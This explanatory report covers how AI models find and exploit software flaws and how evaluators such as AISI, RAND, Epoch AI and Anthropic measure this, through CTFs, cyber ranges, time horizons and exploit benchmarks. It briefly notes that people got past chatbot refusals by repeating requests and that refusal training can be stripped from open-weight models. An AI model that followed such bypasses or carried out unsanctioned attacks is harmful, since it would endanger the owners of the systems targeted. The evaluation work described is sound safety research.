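# AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, and how safety evaluations measure them

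## Vulnerabilities, exploits and cyber ranges

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let a person do things the owner never meant to allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over a machine. For decades, finding and exploiting these mistakes was work for specialists, but AI models now do a growing share of it. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. The model AISI had just tested could carry out attacks that take human professionals days.

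Safety evaluators care about automated attacks because the skill, time and money needed for an attack have always protected many badly defended organisations. Automation reduces all three, and a program that has worked once can run again against the next thousand targets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the cost of attempting a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models from the developer Anthropic, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). None of these models finished the attack. On one of AISI's own real computing systems, a model found a chain of five separate steps by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, for under £150.

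Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to raise their speed, scale and efficiency. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, distinguishes models that speed up capable attackers from models that enable people who could not have attacked at all. Its *CyScenarioBench* treats the second effect as a qualitative change, because a model can explain, plan and troubleshoot for someone who understands little of what is happening.

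### Finding a flaw and using it

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, for which no fix exists. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw that nobody pointed out in advance, while *exploit development* means creating an exploit for a known flaw.

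Finding a software flaw and exploiting it take different skills, much as finding a gap in a board game's rules differs from using it to win. Someone who reads all two hundred pages of a rulebook might notice that no rule stops a player from selling the same property twice. Discovery like this rewards patience, wide coverage and a sense of what the rulebook's writer took for granted. To win by using the gap, a player still has to work out a sequence of moves that gets the right property into the right hands at the right moment, despite the dice and the opponents, and for many gaps no such sequence exists. A brilliant player might find one in minutes once told about the gap, yet never have had the patience to read the rulebook, and the reader who found the gap may be a hopeless player.

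Discovering a software flaw and developing an exploit for it are separate abilities. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Discovery is spotting the faulty lines. Exploit development is finding inputs that corrupt the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's choice of code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that an attacker needs both abilities. That is true of a zero-day, but many flaws have already been discovered and made public by someone else. Many organisations are slow to install the fixes, so a model that can only develop exploits is still useful to an attacker. A model that can only discover flaws mainly helps defenders, who can repair a flaw without exploiting it.

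The available tests also cover exploitation better than discovery. Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered in June 2026 measure how well models build exploits. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another.

An *automated pipeline* combines finding flaws with exploiting them by running AI models through a series of stages without a person doing each step. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, lists the stages of one such system: vulnerability discovery, vulnerability validation, exploitability assessment and patch generation. OpenAI divides the discovery stage between "scout" and "analyst" agents, which are models that act through software tools over many turns. The order of the stages makes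 sense because a suspected flaw may not be real, and a real flaw may be of no use to an attacker. A list of suspected flaws therefore has little value until a person or a program has checked it. A pipeline's results reflect the whole system, since better checking can increase the number of confirmed flaws even when the model that finds them stays the same.

### From exercises to real attacks

Evidence about these skills comes in several forms, and evaluators usually pay for realism with a loss of control.

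The simplest evaluation is the *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise borrowed from competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the set-up: the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the model succeeds if it returns that text. Grading only requires comparing two strings. Public competitions also provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried the same puzzles under time pressure. However, players often post their solutions online, where a model may have read them during training. Most CTFs involve only Linux servers. At most, they consist of a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false leads and almost never any security monitoring. Solving a CTF shows that a model has a particular skill, but it is poor evidence that the model could find its way through a company's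 network.

Some benchmarks use known vulnerabilities from real programs instead of invented puzzles. CyberGym, which is in Epoch AI's benchmark collection, has 1,507 of them. The model reads a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired version. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and a harder goal, which is to run code of the model's choosing, though with standard protections switched off. Benchmarks of this size give fairly precise scores for exploit development, but they cannot measure discovery because the evaluator gives the model the flaw. The highest achievable score is also not always clear. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that the goal is achievable for only 60–70% of its flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks.

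To test discovery, an evaluator can point a model at software in current use and count the previously unknown flaws it finds. The model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, and the software's maintainers can confirm whether it is real. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so the evaluator cannot calculate a success rate. The count also rises with spending as well as with skill. This made it hard for Epoch AI to interpret a surge of reported flaws in spring 2026, when a stronger model and a much larger search budget had arrived together.

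A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines in which a model must carry an attack through many linked steps. Evaluators can reset the network and rerun the test to compare models. A range is less realistic than a search of working software because its builders usually chose the flaws, but it represents the rest of an attack more realistically.

Observed attacks are the only evidence that involves real defenders and attackers with real motives. In late November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). No simulation could have shown what attackers choose to do with these tools. But investigators mostly see attacks that went far enough for someone to notice, they often have to guess how much of the work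 a model did, and they cannot rerun the attack with a different model to find out.

### Inside a cyber range

Security staff trained on cyber ranges long before language models were tested on them, and the term is still used loosely. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) defines range exercises as controlled, interactive training environments that imitate an organisation's network, and it includes defensive work such as responding to incidents. Its ten ranges contain 14 challenges in total, and several come from public collections of practice machines. By Ghanem's criteria, many of these would probably count as elaborate CTFs. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of realism, which is better judged by examining a range's components.

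AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers, so they can include Windows and other systems as well as the usual Linux servers. Firewalls divide the network into segments. The model can reach only some of the machines from its starting point and has to explore to learn what else exists. Information about one part of the network may be stored in another. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals how a distant part of the network is laid out. He argues that tools that generate ranges automatically tend to lose this coherence because they assemble each network from a stock of interchangeable weaknesses. He also suggests that good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending the real networks that a range would imitate.

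AISI's ranges start with the attacker already having a foothold inside the network, so they do not test how a model would get in, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Some of Irregular's scenarios do include this step, with simulated employees who vary in how wary they are.

In a cyber range, the objective is to produce an effect rather than to find a hidden string. The effect may be control of the whole network, the removal of protected data, or a change in how simulated industrial equipment behaves. The *attack chain* is the sequence of steps from the starting position to that objective. In most ranges, the builders plan at least one chain in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an exception, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted chain.

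Ranges differ most in their defences, which strongly affect what a result means. The ranges AISI used in April 2026 had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Missing defences could also hide a model's weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp overall increase in cyber capability from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the two models scored 51% and 52% respectively on evasion. A range without monitoring would have shown the overall increase but not that evasion had barely improved. The paper also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

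Evaluators score a model's performance on a cyber range either by the steps it completes or by whether it achieves the final objective. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, out of 32 on its range The Last Ones. OpenAI reports only whether the model achieved the objective on each of its 15 internal ranges. Counting steps shows progress long before any model finishes, but the steps vary in difficulty, so a gain of six may mean one hard step and five easy ones. The steps also come in order, so a model that stops at step 7 never gets to try step 20, which it might have been able to complete. Achieving the objective is what an attacker wants, but scoring only that doesn't distinguish a model that nearly finished from one that never got started.

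Unlike shorter tests, a cyber range measures how well a model plans, links steps across machines, and recovers from errors. For example, a password found on one machine may open another that the model gave up on an hour earlier, so the model has to remember that machine and go back to it. Irregular reports that models lose track of the situation, take the wrong branch, follow a plan into a dead end, or act on a change in the network that never happened. It also reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence.

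Over a long chain of steps, a modest ability to notice and repair mistakes can be worth more than a good deal of extra technical skill. Suppose a model succeeds at any single step nine times in ten, and the chain has 32 steps. Without retries, it reaches the end in 0.9³² of its runs, or about 3%. If it can notice each failure and try once more with the same odds, its success rate rises to 99% per step and about 72% for the whole chain. The example is simplified, since real steps are not independent and a clumsy failure can close off a route for good. Failure is also hard to interpret because, as AISI points out, the record of a model's progress does not show whether it stalled because it lacked the technical skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan together.

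### Budgets and repeated attempts

To attack a network, a model needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A poor scaffold can cause an evaluation to underestimate what the model can do. AISI thinks its figures for open-weight models are probably slightly low because it did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from those models.

The *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and is used as a measure of computing effort. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) AISI has allowed 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per attempt at its shorter tasks and 100 million per attempt at a range. It found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same absolute amount to the success rate, which is roughly a + b·log₂(T) for a budget of T tokens, at least until it nears its ceiling.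 Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses ten times as many additional tokens.

Longer tasks also need far more tokens. The Decoder reported that in later AISI work, a model used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. A limit of 100 million falls between the last two amounts, so a model that fails a very long task under that limit may have run out of tokens. AISI warns that a single score leaves out how much computing the evaluator allowed. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

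The other choice that shapes a score is how many tries to count. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits the subject, because an attacker who can fail unnoticed needs only one success. If a model has made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts every possible selection of k attempts from those made. The numerator counts the selections that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random selection has no success in it, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that it has at least one.

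In its first recorded results on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 0.30. For k = 5, C(7, 5) is 21 and C(10, 5) is 252, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8, the formula gives exactly 1, because only seven attempts failed and any eight of the ten must include a success. This value results from the small sample and doesn't guarantee a success in the next eight attempts.

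Organisations choose different values of k, and the choice can change a result substantially. AISI generally reports average pass@1. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each of its CTF tasks and reports pass@12, and for its ranges it reports pass@16. A task that a model solves once in 16 attempts has a pass@1 of about 0.06 and a pass@12 of 0.75. Anyone who compares percentages from different organisations without checking k could therefore mistake the effect of the scoring method for a difference in the models' skill.

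### Capability and safeguards

All of these scores measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it is told to attack and has no restrictions. Models available to the public normally have *safeguards*, which are training, filters and monitoring that make them refuse or limit harmful help. AISI has the developers' cyber filters switched off for its tests to measure the most a model can do. A range score therefore does not predict what a customer could get from the same model through an ordinary account. It also does not show that anyone would carry out such an attack, or that the model would start one unasked, since the evaluator supplies the goal.

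Safeguards need to be tested separately from capability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at cyberattacks, so a single "cyber risk" score that combined capability and refusal could have risen or fallen. The thresholds at which developers promise stricter protections, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, refer to capability.

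Refusals can also distort a capability test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks, and counting those refusals as failures would have underrated it. AISI got past them by repeating the request a few times. The difference between what a model can do and what it will do with safeguards matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can often remove the refusal training easily, and the developer cannot monitor those users or cut off their access.

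## Short hacking tasks at RAND and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI chatbots help people who are not expert attackers. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve without it. An uplift study needs a control group because some participants would solve the exercises without AI.

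*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people with some background in cybersecurity. RAND randomly assigned half of them to a group that could use AI and half to a group that could not. The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had up to eight hours. The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a person still had to read each answer and decide what to do with it.

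AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND found that the differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

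That result is only limited evidence of safety. When nearly everyone fails a task, a trial can't detect a modest benefit from AI, because people who got further with its help still count as failures. On the easiest chain, the trial had too few participants to measure the effect precisely. Suppose that half of the 157 were novices, or about 39 in each group, and that about half of them would finish with or without AI. Chance alone would then produce gaps of up to about 22 points in 95% of such trials, so a gap of 18 points could be due to chance. The trial is compatible with either no uplift or substantial uplift for novices on simple attacks.

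Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave beginners a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. These speeds are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the comparison understates how much it sped people up.

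The models' safeguards were on during the trial, so it measured what a member of the public could get out of a chatbot, whereas AISI runs its own tests with the cyber filters off. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past the refusal.

### The same challenges without the people

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second study that largely superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write programs and run commands on a computer. Using the Claude models Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person supervised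 lightly, mainly to deal with frozen processes.

Too much changed between the two studies to say which change mattered most. The later study used newer models and ran them as agents, and an agent that runs its own commands gets the results immediately. It also did without novices, who might misread a good suggestion or give up after repeated errors. A trial that gave novices the 2026 models as plain chatbots would have helped separate these effects.

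RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. The researchers showed that the agent could do so for them, so the conclusion depends on an inference about what a novice would type, which is reasonable given how plain the prompts were. RAND concedes that some non-technical people may still find the installation daunting, but adds that a chatbot can help them with it.

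In one case, a model found and built on work that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see a practical risk in this, because an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may give the next attacker's agent a head start. For evaluators, it also means that success on a used machine is weaker evidence of a model's ability than success on a fresh one.

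The second study changed what seemed worth measuring. An uplift trial measures how much AI helps a person, and the result depends heavily on who that person is when they do much of the work themselves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in a live hacking contest, many teams meant to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it entire tasks under time pressure. Experts benefited more from this because they wrote more detailed technical prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures. Once an agent can finish a task from a prompt that contains no expertise, much of that difference disappears, and it becomes more useful to measure what the agent can do alone.

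Testing an agent alone is also far quicker. RAND's trial took up to eight hours of each participant's time and was published eight months after it began. By then, developers had replaced the chatbots it tested several times. An evaluator can rerun an agent the day a new model is released, for a few dollars. Trials with people are still the better way to learn how ordinary users fare when a chatbot refuses a request.

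### AISI's task suite

AISI's broadest test of what models can do alone is a collection of short CTFs that it calls its narrow cyber suite. The tasks include web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of them, which it sorts by the experience a person would typically need:

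| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI has used the same tasks to test several generations of models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and the best models two years later completed half. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

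OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-tier results as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview means little, because Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than that from one AISI report to the next. The 19-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much harder to attribute to noise.

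The way AISI runs the tasks affects these scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 71 tasks and five attempts at each. The model received feedback on whether it had solved the task, but no hints about partial progress. A wrong guess therefore used some tokens but carried no other penalty.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

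The tiers rank tasks roughly, but AISI also wanted a scale for plotting progress. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses a success rate of 80%. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expected it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model itself may have needed more or less time.

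The calculation starts with how long each task takes a person. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t. The number a reflects the model's general strength, and b is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving gives the 80% horizon, log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b. The 50% horizon, which AISI charted in its 2025 report, is log₂ t = a/b and is always longer. If b is 1, it is about 2.6 times as long. Anyone comparing two published horizons should therefore check the success rate first.

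Errors in the human times matter less if they are consistent. If AISI's experts had overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still grow at the same rate. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious because they distort the growth rate. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so its scale is least certain there.

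AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates horizons, and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year. By 2026 it was also necessary because, without it, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Results depend on the scaffold as well as the cap. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, and its success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. A determined attacker could do the same tuning, so the capped horizon is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

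### Doubling times

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so AISI summarises progress as a doubling time. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026.

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months (1.5 doublings), and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months (about 2.6 doublings). This illustrates how much the doubling time matters and is not a forecast. AISI likewise says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

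Part of the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 comes from the estimates' different starting dates. The chart in AISI's 2025 report goes back to early 2023, when models could only complete tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if nothing changed between November and February. The 2025 chart also relied on experts' estimates of task length, while the later analysis had actual timings for some tasks.

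Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, show a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. A Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reported. This supports the idea that progress sped up around 2024 and that starting the trend line there produces the faster figure. The agreement between groups is reassuring, but less so than if they had used unrelated methods, since AISI took its approach from METR. All of these trends also depend on a fairly small number of leading models. AISI checked that no single model was responsible for its result, and found that leaving out any one gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

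Models can also get worse at some tasks while improving on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A model with double the horizon can usually handle longer tasks, but an organisation shouldn't assume it can do everything its predecessor could.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper line. Across its collection of cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 only 2–3 months ahead. So the jump was real outside AISI's suite too, although its size depends on the model and on what the benchmarks contain. (Results on real software are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

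### Running out of hard tasks

The tasks in AISI's suite were too short to measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The longest takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied after AISI's first evaluation, solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and also solved the sixth every time after AISI removed the token cap.

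A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. If the rate never falls that far within the suite, the horizon has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task, which is why AISI reported very wide upper margins of error for both models. Six tasks are too few to establish the success rate even at the lengths they cover. A model that could reliably solve only 61% of all possible tasks of this kind would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model's success rate is above 80%, and even weaker evidence of how far above.

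GPT-5.5 was near perfect on the longest tasks but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert ones. This is possible because a task's length differs from the expertise it requires. One task may need a decade of experience to see the trick and then take an hour to carry out, while another may be long mainly because it is laborious. Most of GPT-5.5's failures must have come on tasks that would take an expert less than a working day. The suite was therefore saturated as a measure of length before it was saturated as a measure of expertise. The result also contradicts an assumption behind the time horizon, that longer tasks are harder for models.

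In the summer of 2026, AISI published a further estimate, putting the time horizon of frontier models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. Two hours seems low for models that had solved eight-hour tasks under the same cap. The most likely explanation is that the figure comes from a trend line that the newest models had exceeded, and that failures on short but difficult tasks lower the fitted curves. The 14-hour figure may be too high, since it is longer than the longest task AISI had reported having. By late October, AISI's blog listed no newer post on time horizons.

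The suite is still useful for testing models behind the frontier. On the 70-task subset, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well in all four tiers as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. RAND did not test GLM-5.2, but AISI's result suggests that anyone could download a model of similar skill in the month RAND published its study. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

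Adding longer CTFs would extend the scale, but evaluators must time human experts on each new task, and few experts can spare several days for one exercise. Longer CTFs would also still test isolated skills on undefended systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need to test AI systems against defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, though they acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. AISI was already building longer attacks into cyber ranges, but in May 2026 it had only two ranges, too few to calculate a time horizon.

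## Claude Mythos Preview and the difference between finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic, like AISI, was running out of hard tasks. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the model already scored near the maximum on most of the benchmarks that the company's security researchers used. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give another reason for moving on from benchmarks of old flaws, which is that a model may rely on memory instead of skill. When they asked the model to exploit some known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to already published solutions.

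Carlini and colleagues turned to searching real software for zero-days, which a model cannot have memorised and which maintainers can then fix. They accept that the model may still have learned from thousands of similar flaws, as human researchers do, and say that its exploits relied on well-understood techniques.

### Searching real software

Anthropic put each program and its source code in a container with no internet access. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It focused on a different file in each run so that hundreds of runs would not all return the same flaw. In a final run, the model reviewed the reports and discarded those that were correct but trivial.

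Most of the flaws were errors in how a program handles memory. Carlini and colleagues chose these partly because an automatic checker can confirm them. In earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports about its Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No automatic checker can confirm that a login page lets in the wrong person, because recognizing that mistake requires knowing what the page is for. The low rate of false reports for memory flaws therefore may not carry over to other kinds of flaws.

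A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the search cost roughly $500 per finding, not counting the cost of checking them. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000. One flaw found there was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

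Anthropic also reported thousands more flaws that it believed were of high or critical severity. Experts it hired checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Selection is a bigger concern, because Anthropic sends the experts the reports it already considers most severe, and the rest may be less accurate.

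Outsiders could verify little of this in April. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash works like a fingerprint, so when Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that it is the document Anthropic held in April, though not that its contents are correct.

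Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them repair important software first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which later made it hard to tell how much of the programme's results came from the model.

### Exploiting the same Firefox flaws

The clearest evidence of a jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview comes from a test that measured only exploitation. Anthropic asked each model to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found and Mozilla had since fixed. The flaws were in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more.

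Both models worked from the same flaws, so the difference must come from exploit development. Its exact size is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts and the figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than different flaws. The test also left out defences including Firefox's process sandbox, which separates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked in the test would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

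Another of Anthropic's tests involved both finding and exploiting flaws. Each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the top level, where an attacker controls what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

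Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine take full control of it.

### Benchmarks that supply the flaw

Other developers could not rerun Anthropic's private tests to compare their own models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it came out. Academic researchers published two harder benchmarks the month after the model's release.

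The older *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, and its main task only requires a model to crash the program. A crash confirms that a flaw is real, but most of the work of building an exploit comes after it. Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated by June 2026. It estimated that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve, and noted that leading models succeed more than 95% of the time if a crash caused by any flaw counts.

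*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in exploiting a flaw, beyond causing a crash. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with V8's standard defences switched on. It divides an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Programs check each capability automatically, so a model cannot score by merely claiming success. The model receives a description of the flaw and the official fix, which makes the test similar to attacking someone who has not yet installed an update.

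Lee and Brumley limit each attempt to 300 turns. They avoided a time limit because it would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day, and a spending limit because prices vary widely between providers. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and with OpenAI's own scaffold. The public models could usually reach the faulty code and cause a crash, but they generally could not get past V8's sandbox, which confines the damage a flaw can do.

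Mythos Preview's partial scores are less dramatic than its count of complete exploits might suggest. On the 18 May leaderboard, it averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities when the test software prompted it to use its remaining turns, and 9.55 without that prompting, according to the blog post *ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder* (2026).

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit, with the main defences switched off. It must retrieve a hidden flag, and an AI judge then checks that the model used the supplied flaw.

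Epoch AI's working figure is that 65% of these flaws can be exploited, which makes the maximum score 0.65 × 898, or about 584. A model with 200 successes would have a raw score of 22% (200/898) and an adjusted score of 34% (200/584). Across the creators' range of 60–70%, the adjusted score would be between 32% and 37%. The adjustment multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how models compare with one another, but it does show that the benchmark will saturate sooner than the raw scores suggest.

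| Model | Successes with the supplied flaw | Raw score | Adjusted score | Flags captured by any route | Successes that survived standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% | 27% | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% | 21% | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% | 9% | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% | 3% | 36 | 0 |

For the final column, Wang and colleagues reran the tasks each model had completed, this time with standard defences on. These defences stopped Mythos Preview on 71% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 on 83%.

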